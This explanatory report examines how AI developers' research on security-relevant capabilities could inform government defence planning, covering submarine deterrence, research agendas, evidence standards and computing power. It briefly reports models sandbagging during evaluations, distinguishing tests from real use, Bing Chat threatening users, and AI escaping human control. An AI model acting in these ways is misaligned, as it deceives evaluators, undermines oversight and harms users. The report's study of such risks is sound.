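# Research by AI developers to inform governments about security-relevant AI capabilities

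## Why governments need technical evidence from AI developers

The companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, hold much of the evidence about what those models can do and how fast they are improving. Some of this evidence bears on national security. A security-relevant capability is something an AI system can do that could change the military, intelligence or coercive power of states or smaller groups, such as finding flaws in the software that runs a power grid or speeding up research on sensors that detect submarines. These developers test their models for some of these capabilities, and governments want the results because they must plan their defences long before anyone can know what AI will be able to do.

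Most of this research concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable at a given time. The group changes quickly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) listed OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as frontier models of March 2025, but newer models have since overtaken both.

### Weapons last for decades, models for months

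Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect failure or unacceptable retaliation. A state that expects a nuclear response, for example, has good reason not to strike first. Nuclear deterrence depends largely on a second-strike force, meaning weapons that can survive a surprise attack and be used to retaliate. Missile submarines are the standard example because they are hard to find and therefore hard to destroy.

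The US Navy is building twelve Columbia-class missile submarines to replace fourteen ageing Ohio-class boats. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Columbia (SSBN-826) Class Ballistic Missile Submarine Program* (2025), the Navy has called this its top priority since 2013, bought the first boat in fiscal year 2021 and bought the second in 2024. A later edition gives an estimated delay of 17 months for the first delivery. The Ohio boats entered service from the early 1980s with a design life of 42 years, according to the defence outlet 19FortyFive. If the new boats last about as long, the engineers who settled their design in the 2010s had to guess at the state of undersea sensing in the 2070s. Submarines are an extreme case, but GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found in 2026 that major weapons programmes take over 12 years on average to deliver a capability.

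AI models change within months. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition of a scientific assessment that grew out of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park, cites an estimate that the complexity of the software tasks AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months. If that trend continued for twelve years, complexity would double about twenty times, increasing by a factor of more than one million. The trend may not continue, so that figure is not a reliable basis for planning, but it shows how little planners can infer from today's models about AI capabilities in the year a weapon ordered today will arrive.

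*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, combines the two timescales in a thought experiment. If by 2030 AI made undersea sensing advance ten times faster than before, the next decade would bring a century of ordinary progress, and by 2040 navies would face sensors they had not expected until about 2130. By the paper's estimate, the science would then be fifty years ahead of where it was expected to be at the end of the Columbia-class submarines' service life, and the twelfth boat would not yet have made its first deployment.

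The tenfold speed-up is an assumption, and faster research will not expose a quiet submarine if detecting it is physically impossible. Still, a navy cannot learn from its own records whether AI could speed up a military science tenfold, twofold or hardly at all. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written at the Los Alamos National Laboratory, goes further and argues that the current US defence programme, designed before capable machine intelligence existed, cannot by itself preserve national security against AI-enabled threats. Jason Pruet is an author of both papers, so they are not independent judgements. Other experts see less urgency. In the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), some placed severe risks decades away, while others placed them within the next few years.

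### What developers know and outsiders do not

Developers know what data they used to train a model, which safety problems arose during development and how the model performed in internal tests. Much of this information stays inside the company, as Bengio and colleagues describe. The leading companies also have internal systems that are more capable than their public ones, so a government that looks only at released products learns about the most advanced capabilities late.

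Outsiders cannot easily close the gap by building their own model, because developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and at that rate the largest training runs will pass $1 billion by 2027. Knowing the computing cost of a given level of performance helps governments judge which states and groups could afford to reach it. Companies also hold records of how customers use their models, and their security analyses provide some of the evidence that state-associated groups use AI in cyber operations.

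Developers were once more open. OpenAI published details of its GPT-3 model's architecture, training recipe and data in 2020, and Google published detailed scaling results in 2022. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* cites both examples and urges companies to return to that norm. Some reasons for the change are respectable, such as protecting trade secrets and keeping models secure, but others are less so. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes the case of Bing Chat, a Microsoft assistant that sometimes threatened its users in early 2023. Microsoft fixed the product but never published a report on what had gone wrong.

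Pruet and colleagues compare the present with the early Cold War, when thinking about deterrence and non-proliferation depended on technical input from nuclear scientists. Governments depend on technical input now too, but the comparison fits the people supplying it less well. Governments employed or funded most nuclear weapons scientists, whereas frontier models belong to companies that sell them and may face regulation because of what they disclose.

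### The terms of measurement

Training compute is the computing power used to create a model. According to Pruet and colleagues, the largest models available in early 2026 took more than ten billion times as much training compute as the largest models of 2010. Inference compute is the computing power used to run a finished model. Since autumn 2024, developers have made large gains by using more inference compute, which lets a model work through many intermediate steps before it answers.

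A scaling law is a measured regularity that links such inputs to performance. In its simplest form it reads

L = a × C^(−b)

where L is the model's error in predicting text, C is the training compute, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to models they have already trained. If b is 0.05, for example, every tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by about 11 per cent. A developer can use such a law to estimate the error of a model that does not exist yet. It cannot read off from L whether that model will find software flaws or help design a better sonar, and Bengio and colleagues note that developers cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge in a new model.

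Governments need capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, as distinct from what it tends to do or is allowed to do. For example, a tester might turn off a model's safety restrictions and have it try to break into a practice computer network. The result depends heavily on elicitation, which is the effort, tools and computing used to bring out the model's best performance. Elicitation can include letting the model run code and reason for an hour instead of a minute. Pruet and colleagues point out that many tasks that are impossible for a model at low reasoning effort become achievable with enough computing. A failed test may therefore mean that the model lacks the capability, or only that the tester stopped too early.

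Uplift is how much better people perform a task with an AI model than with ordinary resources. If 30 of 100 novices complete a laboratory procedure with the internet alone, and 45 of 100 complete it with the internet and a model, the uplift is 15 percentage points. A capability threshold is a level of model ability, set in advance, at which a developer or government treats a risk as different in kind. A common example is the ability to give novices meaningful help in making biological weapons. In 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models had this ability.

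### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. Acting early may lock in measures that are ineffective or harmful, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

The term comes from a debate about rules for AI, but the dilemma is harsher in defence because a navy cannot turn a submarine into something else the way a parliament can amend a bad law. If a navy gives up its submarines because AI-enabled sensors might one day reveal them, and those sensors are never built, it has given up a working deterrent unnecessarily. If it waits until someone demonstrates the sensors, it may need more than a decade to field a replacement.

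The main objection is that demands for more evidence can become a reason for delay. Casper and colleagues describe how industries stressed scientific doubt to put off regulation in disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped run such a campaign, later called the demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues add that a record without disasters is weak evidence about harms that have no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times without disaster before it exploded in 1986, and that record was one reason engineers neglected the warnings.

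This history shows that industries have abused the call for evidence, but not that any particular call is an abuse, and Casper and colleagues warn against treating everyone who makes one as a single camp. More usefully, they distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is substantive, while requiring nutrition labels is procedural. Thin evidence can justify postponing a ban, but it is a reason to introduce disclosure requirements sooner, because they produce the missing evidence. Casper and colleagues list fifteen such measures, including registering frontier models with a government body, reporting internal risk assessments, documenting computing use and reporting incidents.

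Companies may object that the paperwork is a burden and a first step towards heavier control. Casper and colleagues answer that the major developers have already promised some of the most demanding items, and that heavier control would come only if the new information persuaded policymakers to adopt it. The second answer is less reassuring to companies than to legislatures, but it is hard to fault on democratic grounds.

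The two sides of this dispute are closer than its tone suggests. Casper and colleagues criticised a 2024 article, whose first author was Rishi Bommasani, for arguing that far-reaching policy should meet a high standard of evidence, and for omitting the industry ties of five of its seventeen authors. A year later, Bommasani was a lead writer of the California report, which counts prediction, modelling, simulation and adversarial testing as evidence alongside observed harm. The report also recommends policies that generate more evidence.

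A defence ministry can pay for tests and ask developers for data now, while leaving the future of its submarine fleet undecided. But procurement decisions have fixed deadlines, and delaying a decision past its deadline for further study usually means keeping the existing plan.

### Four tests for the evidence

Evidence about future capabilities helps with such decisions if it measures what is relevant to them, outsiders can check it, and it arrives in time to be used.

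Looking ahead is the hardest of these for ordinary testing, because an evaluation describes a model that already exists. A planner choosing equipment for the 2040s needs some basis for claims about later models, such as a trend, a scaling law or a forecaster with a good record. Any of these can fail. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) discusses an argument by Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, that security officials should make their predictions explicit and also prepare for them to be wrong.

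A test has what researchers call construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A model that scores well on the entrance exam for US law schools may still be unable to practise law, and one that answers virology questions well may still be unable to help anyone carry out harmful biological work. Low scores can also mislead, because some risks appear only when people connect a model to tools or use it with determination. Models have also become better at telling tests from real use, and in experiments some have performed below their ability when evaluated, which researchers call sandbagging.

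Outside checks matter because a developer may exaggerate its model's dangerous capabilities to advertise it, or play them down to protect sales. The Federation of American Scientists wants agencies to be able to judge such claims without relying entirely on the companies' word. Bommasani and colleagues call their approach "trust but verify". Companies also have a legal motive to avoid writing dangers down, since a plaintiff can later use an engineer's worried email in court. Casper and colleagues propose that developers give authorities the full documents and the public a redacted version. A similar arrangement could work for security research, with government scientists who have clearance checking results that nobody should publish.

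The Federation of American Scientists recommends that, for any proposal, policymakers ask whether the evidence will arrive before the risks or benefits are locked in, and whether anyone can collect it faster. Developers may have moved on to the next model by the time an evaluation gives a firm answer about one.

Few kinds of evidence do well on all four criteria. A controlled trial with human participants can come close to measuring what matters, but it is slow. A trend line is quick to update and extends further into the future, but it usually tracks a benchmark score, and inferring a military effect from that score is guesswork. Tests on unreleased models give the earliest warning, but outsiders have the least access to those models.

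## What the published research agendas ask

Three documents from late 2025 and 2026 try to identify the most important security-related topics for AI developers to study. They come from OpenAI; Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory; and The Anthropic Institute, a research unit inside Anthropic. OpenAI's February 2026 paper deals most directly with what developers themselves should find out.

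### OpenAI's interviews

Pruet and colleagues asked what AI developers should investigate so that governments can prepare. Jason Pruet is a physicist who made a career in the US national laboratories and the civil service. One of his three co-authors, Josh Achiam, is OpenAI's chief futurist, a job he describes in *Introducing Our Chief Futurist* as studying how the world will change in response to AI.

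The authors read earlier studies and interviewed senior figures in national security, science and economics. They name eighteen people in their acknowledgements, including H. R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term; Jon Finer, a deputy national security adviser under Joe Biden; Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary; and the director of Los Alamos. The economists are Neil Thompson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI's own chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji.

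None of the interviewees expressed confidence that they could predict how AI will affect international security. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said decision-makers hear both that AI "will end the human race" and that it "can't add 4 digit numbers". Many interviewees worried less about the technology than about whether armed forces could absorb it. Danzig compared a military that can't to someone sitting at a feast with their jaw wired shut.

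The paper covers general-purpose models and leaves out narrow military systems, such as those that recognise targets in images. It also leaves out the effect of AI on human thinking and trust, though it describes this effect as important. It makes no predictions about dates.

### Twelve questions in three groups

Pruet and colleagues argue that general advances in technology have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons have. For example, the marine chronometer, a clock for commercial navigation, let ships determine their longitude, which left countries that had been safe from European navies vulnerable to them. They therefore sort their questions by three "pathways" through which AI could change relations between states: the ability to use and deter force, the resources on which national power depends, and how well a state understands its competitors.

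They list twelve technical uncertainties. They give reasons for each pathway but not for each question, so the decisions in the right-hand column below are partly inferred.

| Pathway | Question | Decision that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Force and deterrence | When and how will AI speed up science that has military uses? | Whether to keep, change or back up weapons that must last for decades |
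| | How far will AI reduce the resources needed for cyber, chemical, biological and other attacks? | How much to spend on protection against small groups |
| | What would let AI outdo people at strategy, planning and negotiation? | Whether commanders and diplomats should rely on AI advice, and how to face opponents who do |
| Resources | Will computing power become a decisive resource for national power? | Whether to treat chips and data centres as strategic assets |
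| | How far will a country's inference compute shape its growth and military advantage? | How much computing to build, and how much to reserve for defence |
| | How much computing and research will it take to reach key capability thresholds? | Which states and groups to watch, and how soon |
| | How will the cost of training and running frontier models change? | Whether controls on chips and models can still work |
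| Understanding of competitors | Can AI work out protected information from information that nobody protects? | What to keep secret, and how long a plan can depend on a secret |
| | How well can AI turn data from many sources into useful advice, even under deception and time pressure? | How much weight to give AI in intelligence and command |
| | How far will AI shorten decisions in complex operations? | Where to insist on slower human steps in a crisis |
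| | Could AI make major discoveries inside a data centre with little for outsiders to see? | What signs of a rival's progress intelligence agencies should look for |
| | How well will AI forecast and shape people's behaviour? | How to protect officials and the public from manipulation |

The paper examines one question from each group in detail. For force and deterrence, the question is how AI affects military science, which includes the submarine example. For resources, it is what happens when one country has much more AI computing power than another. The answer depends on whether capability rises smoothly with computing power or jumps, since a jump could give the weaker side a reason to attack first.

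The third question they choose is whether AI will shorten how long states can keep secrets. They distinguish "social secrets", such as what ministers said in a meeting about war plans, from "technological secrets", such as an algorithm or a trick of weapons physics. AI might guess a social secret from patterns in how people behave. Anyone clever enough can rediscover a technological secret without stealing it, and so could a capable AI. The British signals agency GCHQ, for instance, discovered public-key cryptography and kept it secret for years before others described it openly.

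The same technology could make a state's own secrets less safe and its rival's progress harder to see. Large scientific projects have needed many people and heavy investment, which gave other states some view of them. A discovery made inside a data centre might leave far fewer traces.

### The submarine example, step by step

The calculation behind the submarine example is short. Suppose that from 2030 undersea sensing research runs s times faster than it used to. In year t, the science will have reached the level that planners would otherwise have expected in the year

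2030 + s × (t − 2030)

With s = 10 and t = 2040, the result is 2130. Ten years have brought a hundred years of progress.

The comparison with the Columbia-class submarines also depends on when they enter and leave service. *USS District of Columbia (SSBN-826) Back on Track for 2028 Delivery* (Gossrow, 2026) reports that the first boat should arrive in 2028 and that the class has a 42-year service life. In spring 2026 the delivery was at risk of slipping beyond 2030, but the shipyard has since more than doubled its weekly output. The Navy ordered that boat in fiscal year 2021, so it will have taken about seven years to build. Under the plan described by the Congressional Research Service, the Navy would order the twelfth boat in 2035. At the same pace, that boat would arrive around 2042 and retire around 2084. Sensing science in 2040 would then be 46 years ahead of the level expected when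 the boat retires, close to the paper's figure of fifty.

The result depends on the value of s, and Pruet and colleagues do not derive the factor of ten from data. It matches a goal they quote from Microsoft's chief executive, to fit the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25.

The paper's most dramatic numbers depend on a tenfold speed-up, but a smaller one would still be a problem for the navy. At five times the old pace, sensing would reach the level expected for 2084 by about 2041, before the twelfth boat arrived. At twice the old pace, it would reach that level in 2057, and the boat would spend its last 27 years facing sensors more advanced than its designers had expected.

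How large could the speed-up be? Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, applies a rule from computer design, Amdahl's law, to work that people do with AI. If a share q of the original working time cannot be shortened, and AI makes everything else k times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (q + (1 − q)/k)

If a fraction q of the original research time cannot be shortened, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/q, even if AI does the rest instantly. A tenfold gain is possible only if q is at most a tenth. In undersea sensing, the slow part would include building instruments and testing them at sea. If the slow part takes half the original time, research can at most double in speed. Liang's own model concerns decisions that need human judgement, and Liang notes that physical delays come on top of them. The model is deliberately simple and is not a measurement of any laboratory.

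In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) divided biomedical research into nine tasks, from reading the literature to publishing the results, and reviewed studies of how much AI speeds them up. They found that the systems of the time could roughly double the pace, though newer models have probably exceeded that. They estimated that future systems might speed up physical tasks by up to 25 times and cognitive tasks by up to 100 times.

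Both ceilings are well above ten, so a tenfold speed-up is not absurd. But even a little unavoidable waiting reduces the overall gain. If 6 per cent of the original time could not be shortened and everything else ran 25 times faster, the overall gain would be about tenfold. Hebenstreit and colleagues expect limits of this kind from biology, from shortages of equipment and data, and from the need for human oversight. Pruet and colleagues do not break undersea sensing down in the same way.

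The example also assumes that faster research leads to better detection. Nuclear reactors give off antineutrinos, particles that pass through seawater almost unhindered, so a detector could in principle use them to find a nuclear submarine. *Locating nuclear-powered submarines with antineutrinos (2026)* revisits the idea because detectors have improved and more countries now operate or want missile submarines. It also cites a detailed Cold War analysis by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, which reached a rather negative conclusion about detection in the open ocean.

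Pruet and colleagues suggest that magnetic detection is more promising. A metal hull slightly disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and superconducting sensors are extremely sensitive to such disturbances. These sensors would be easier to use at sea if they worked at higher temperatures, and researchers have begun using generative AI to look for suitable materials. When the paper appeared, nobody had confirmed a breakthrough.

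### Los Alamos and the case for trying it

In the Los Alamos paper of November 2025, Generous and colleagues prefer to start with the technical environment, meaning how AI changes the speed, cost and difficulty of research in general. Many government studies instead take one threat at a time, such as an attack on nuclear command systems or a new kind of missile. Generous and colleagues argue that it is often easier to warn about a class of threats than to work out how to build each one. A list of separate dangers could also wrongly suggest that a government will be safe once it has dealt with every item.

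They argue that defence planning relies on weapons development and scientific progress keeping pace with each other. They claim that AI will break this link, and give three examples of AI overtaking earlier trends. At the pace of 1994 to 2016, predictions of protein shapes would not have become as accurate as those of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold until the 2070s. One AI weather model ran 45,000 times faster than traditional simulations, a gain that faster computers alone would not have brought until 2045. A materials project listed nearly 400,000 new stable compounds, more than a century's worth at the earlier rate of discovery.

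These cases show that an analyst in 2015 could have been badly wrong about particular fields. They are weaker evidence of a general speed-up, because they were picked after the fact and each concerns a step that computers can do. For example, someone with a list of stable compounds still has to make a useful aircraft coating.

The paper's main proposal is for the US national laboratories to build an "AI Factory for Defense Science", an experiment that would apply AI to military research problems at large scale. It argues that no theory can predict what 100,000 AI agents on a supercomputer would discover, so a government has to run them to find out. The best candidates are problems whose solutions are easy to check, because AI has lowered the cost of each attempt so much that even a tiny chance of success can justify it. The results would show what an adversary with similar models might find,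 ideally before such models spread widely.

A success in such a search would prove that the discovery was possible. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the weakness might not exist or a different model with more computing power might have found it. Easy checks are also less common than the paper implies. A computer can quickly confirm that a codebreaking method works, but a new way to detect submarines can pass a simulation and still fail at sea.

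Generous and colleagues also call it "a reasonable guess" that adversaries already use such systems, or soon will, to produce tens of thousands of breakthroughs in military technology each week. They give no evidence for that number and acknowledge knowing of no AI discovery that has yet undermined US military superiority. Laboratories like theirs would also receive the money for the new computers. That is a reason to have outsiders help choose the problems and judge the results, though it doesn't make the experiment a bad idea.

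### The Anthropic Institute

Anthropic published the Institute's research agenda on 7 May 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark leads the Institute, which combines a team that tests the limits of the company's models with two others that study their social and economic effects. When announcing the Institute, Anthropic said it has information "that only the builders of frontier AI systems possess". The company promises to report candidly on what it learns.

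Anthropic's agenda has four parts, and much of it concerns jobs, growth and everyday use. The part on threats asks whether AI will give attackers a lasting advantage in hacking and biology, and whether building it into military command systems favours the attacker. It also asks whether automatic software repair and other fast defences can keep up with AI-enabled attacks, and what the AI equivalent would be of the hotline the United States and the Soviet Union had for nuclear emergencies. Such a line might have to connect a company with a government, or two companies.

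The part on research deals with AI that helps to build better AI. Anthropic asks how to measure the overall speed of AI research, and whether such measures could give early warning of an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation of AI speeds up the creation of the next. It also asks how to run a "fire drill" to test the decisions of company leaders, boards and governments in that situation, and who should have the power to slow things down. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) comments that laboratories do not draw up fire drills for problems they think are decades away. That is a fair inference about what Anthropic expects, but its expectations are only weak evidence of what will happen.

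Anthropic calls this a "living agenda" that it will revise as evidence comes in. It promises to publish more detail about how AI tools have sped up its own work, but sets no dates for answering the security questions.

### Agreement, disagreement and what a test could settle

All three documents start from the problem that AI changes faster than institutions do. In Anthropic's agenda, these institutions are regulators, insurers and builders of infrastructure rather than armed forces. OpenAI and Anthropic both observe that models tend to improve at many things together, so progress in ordinary programming may bring progress in hacking. The OpenAI and Los Alamos papers share an author, and three of the eighteen interviewees are senior managers at Los Alamos, so the agreement between the two papers is weaker evidence than it seems.

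The agendas differ in how much certainty they express. Generous and colleagues have concluded that the present US defence programme cannot preserve security by itself. When Anthropic announced the Institute, it predicted "far more dramatic progress" within two years. Pruet and colleagues treat it as an open question whether AI will speed up military science at all, although they think the case that it will is getting stronger.

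The agendas also cover different subjects. None of OpenAI's twelve questions is about AI speeding up its own development or escaping human control. The first is a major topic in Anthropic's agenda, and Generous and colleagues treat an uncontrolled AI as a possible threat that deterrence could not stop.

Some of the questions are nearly ready to test. Researchers can measure the current cost of training and running a frontier model and update the figure every year. Trials with human volunteers can measure how much AI helps people with hacking or biology. A military exercise in which one staff has AI and another does not could show how much AI shortens the time taken to make decisions. Researchers can also measure the core of Anthropic's question about fast defences by comparing how long defenders take to repair a software flaw with how long attackers take to exploit it.

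Other questions combine something measurable with a forecast. A developer can measure how much faster a group of chemists works with today's model, but when AI will transform military science depends on models that do not yet exist. The question about computing as a "decisive" resource cannot be answered until someone defines "decisive". Pruet and colleagues ask more clearly whether a country with ten times its adversary's AI computing could make discoveries at a decisively faster pace. An experiment could vary the computing tenfold and count the problems solved, but the experimenters would still have to define a decisive lead.

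The question of what will enable AI to surpass people at strategy assumes that something will. If researchers tried a method and it failed, the question would remain open. It would be easier to test if it specified a task, a group of human experts and the margin by which AI must beat them.

### What interviews can establish

Interviews are good evidence of what decision-makers do not know and which answers they would use. A former deputy national security adviser can say which facts were missing when a decision was due, but has no special knowledge of what a model will be able to do in 2035. None of the eighteen interviewees claimed to have such knowledge.

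The method has weaknesses even for the first purpose. Pruet and colleagues do not report their questions, how they chose the interviewees, or how many people held each view. They quote five of the eighteen by name. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a concern that "many" shared came from ten people or four. All eighteen have worked for American institutions, and five have worked in the US nuclear weapons complex. No Chinese or Russian official took part, although several arguments depend on how a rival government would react if it fell behind.

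*AI National Security Scenarios*, published by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian research institute, reports on a one-day workshop in Ottawa in March 2025. CIGI held it with the office that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About thirty people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. This encourages officials to speak freely, but it prevents readers from weighing a remark by its source. Canada is also a close US ally, so the workshop reveals little about how the Chinese or Russian governments see AI.

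Hebenstreit and colleagues got more precise answers from interviews by asking eight senior biomedical researchers about the individual tasks in their framework. The researchers doubted that AI would greatly speed up the design and execution of experiments, but found large gains plausible in writing and publishing papers. Eight people are too few to settle the matter, but their doubt is specific enough to test by timing experiments.

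People who use AI every day can still give unreliable answers to precise questions about it. Anthropic surveyed use of its model for a risk report in February 2026. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, concluded in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR criticised the small sample and the framing of the questions, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

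In the OpenAI interviews, people often described adoption, meaning whether armed forces can put AI to use, as the decisive factor, but none of the twelve questions in the table covers it. The authors looked for uncertainties that AI developers could help reduce, and they may have thought adoption was a matter for governments. But a state with weaker models could gain more from them than a rival that never learns to use its better ones. All eight biomedical researchers likewise named the uptake of new tools as a critical bottleneck.

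The OpenAI paper names twelve uncertainties but offers no method for reducing most of them. It does call for large studies of how AI affects science, and it suggests two ways to measure a country's computing resources. The authors describe their goal as modest. They argue that many communities will have to work on the problem for years, and that a shared list of uncertainties gives them a common way to interpret new results. They also think uncertainty is already doing harm, because it makes costly changes to defence look premature and so creates a "false stability". Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, adds in Achiam's newsletter that waiting for certainty can give competitors time to learn by doing.

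It is reasonable to list the questions first, and the list has some practical use. If a developer announces that its model has found a new superconductor, for instance, a defence ministry can use the list to see that the news is relevant to submarines. But the list does not specify how large a result must be to justify changing a plan. For submarines, a first step would be to estimate how much of a sensor's development time is spent on construction and sea trials. Navies hold much of that information, while developers know more about how far AI could shorten the rest.

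## Whether computing power decides national power

The gap in AI computing power between the United States and China is not far from the tenfold gap Pruet and colleagues ask about. Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, uses customs records to estimate where AI chips end up. According to its *AI chips*, 72 per cent of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips made in China.

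The effect of this seven-to-one ratio on security depends on whether capability rises smoothly or in jumps as computing power increases, and on how quickly the weaker side can catch up.

### Waiting or striking first

Pruet and colleagues imagine two nations. One leads in AI and can either race ahead or sign an agreement that keeps the two roughly equal. The other is permanently behind and can either wait or attack the leader's AI programme. Pruet and colleagues describe the incentives in words, but a simple inequality can express the trailing nation's choice.

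Suppose the trailing nation believes that, if it waits, its rival will gain a decisive advantage with probability p, and that this would cost it D. An attack would cost C, including the damage from retaliation, and would stop the rival with probability s. The expected loss from waiting is p × D. The expected loss from attacking is C + (1 − s) × p × D, since a failed attack leaves the danger in place. Attacking is the smaller loss if

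s × p × D > C

Suppose the end of national independence counts as a loss of 100, and an attack brings the attacker a loss of 40 and works half the time. If AI brings gradual gains, the trailing nation may be certain to fall behind but lose only 10. An attack would then prevent an expected loss of 0.5 × 1 × 10 = 5, which is less than 40, so the nation waits. If AI brings one abrupt and decisive gain, the loss D from falling behind is 100, and an attack would prevent an expected loss of 50 × p, where p is the probability of falling behind. The nation then attacks only if it thinks p is above 0.8.

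The numbers are invented, but they illustrate that abrupt gains make an attack worthwhile only if the trailing nation is fairly sure that its rival is about to make them. In this example, a technical finding that lowered its estimate of that probability from 0.9 to 0.6 would prevent a war, and a finding that raised it by the same amount could start one. Developers therefore cannot assume that publishing evidence about sudden gains will always make the world safer.

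A nation that waits this year can usually still attack next year, when it will know more. Gradual gains preserve that option, which is why Pruet and colleagues think a nation's belief that it has time to respond is stabilising. Low-cost forms of attack are destabilising. If a deniable cyberattack on a data centre cost only 5 and worked one time in five, the trailing nation would attempt it as soon as p passed 0.25.

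Pruet and colleagues say that game theory can formalise their argument, but they refer readers to a 2022 review of defence applications instead of solving the game themselves. The political scientist James Fearon described the general logic in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He showed that a declining state may attack a rising one even when a peaceful deal would leave both better off, because the rising state cannot bind itself not to use its strength later. The larger and faster the expected shift in power, the stronger the temptation to attack.

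Fearon nonetheless doubts that AI will produce such a shift between nuclear powers. In an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would not make it safe to attack a well-prepared nuclear state. The attacker could not rehearse the operation in real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or find other ways to deliver them. If the trailing nation keeps a working nuclear deterrent, its loss from its rival's AI might be 30 instead of 100. The left side could then never exceed 15, and the nation would wait.

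Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection, points out that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly fears for its deterrent will still put D at 100. Mueller's three ways to avert an attack correspond closely to terms in the inequality. Hiding or hardening data centres lowers s, a credible threat of retaliation raises C, and reassurance, for example by sharing technology, lowers p or D.

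The contributors disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. Sarah Kreps thinks a quick, open race might be, because the greatest danger lies in a long period when nobody knows how close a rival is. Miles Brundage thinks speed is itself dangerous because companies and states cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument depends on the race being open, but competitors have good reasons to keep their progress secret.

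### Traps and planning depth

A small lead in computing could bring a sudden advantage if it lets one side plan slightly further ahead. Pruet and colleagues define a planning horizon as the number of decisions ahead over which a system can reliably judge consequences. They define a trap as a move that looks attractive at first but turns out badly after a certain number of further decisions. They give changes to military supply lines as a classic example.

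For example, an army might capture a lightly defended port because it shortens its supply route. Eight decisions later, it finds that everything it needs must cross one exposed bridge. A staff that can plan only seven decisions ahead will take the port, while a staff that can plan eight ahead will leave it alone. In general, side A can use a trap of depth d against side B if

horizon of B < d ≤ horizon of A

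Searching deeper takes much more computing. If a planner has b options at each decision, there are b^n possible sequences of n decisions. With exhaustive search, ten times as much computing lets the planner look log 10 / log b decisions further ahead, which is about two if b is 3 and one if b is 10. Better search methods get further by skipping most of the sequences. Still, a large lead in computing may give only a small lead in depth, though by the trap argument a small lead could matter.

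The advantage could appear suddenly or gradually, depending on how the depths of real traps are distributed. If most traps are about eight decisions deep, a side that goes from planning seven decisions ahead to eight gains a great deal at once. If depths are spread evenly between three and thirty, each extra decision reveals a few more traps and the advantage grows gradually. Pruet and colleagues expect jumps when planning passes "typical trap depths", but they provide no data on those depths.

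Computing also cannot supply facts that a planner lacks. If each predicted step has a 90 per cent chance of being right, a chain of eight has a 43 per cent chance of being right throughout. In a confused war, both sides' horizons might be much shorter than the depth their computers could search. Pruet and colleagues include noise in their definition for this reason, but they don't estimate how much it matters.

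They also see a risk of unintended escalation. A side that expects its opponent to be short-sighted has reason to set many traps, since each one brings a large gain if it works and only a moderate loss if the opponent avoids it.

Tests of hacking ability offer some evidence on whether capability rises smoothly with computing power. Lyptus Research measured the hacking tasks that models could complete by how long they would take a human. The Decoder reports that one OpenAI model went from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when the testers let it use ten million tokens (chunks of text, often a word or part of one) instead of two million. Five times the computing therefore extended the tasks about 3.4-fold. That looks gradual, but two data points are too few to establish a trend.

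New models can produce larger surprises. Two closed models released in April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability that the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had seen since it began testing. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. A jump of that size is a serious problem for people who defend computer networks, but it is much smaller than the decisive leap in the abrupt scenario. It fits better with what Pruet and colleagues call "spiky AI", which is extraordinarily good in a few narrow areas.

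### How fast computing grows

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You). It grew about sixfold in 2023. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) mentions signs of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Epoch AI estimates that the total stock of AI computing power, which includes chips sold earlier, has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

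Calculating speed doesn't fully measure what a chip can do, because the chip must also read the model from memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run its trained parameters. Its trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 Nvidia chips needs almost a millisecond to read them once, and must do so at every step of writing an answer. The rack can serve many users with each reading, but every user's documents add more data to read.

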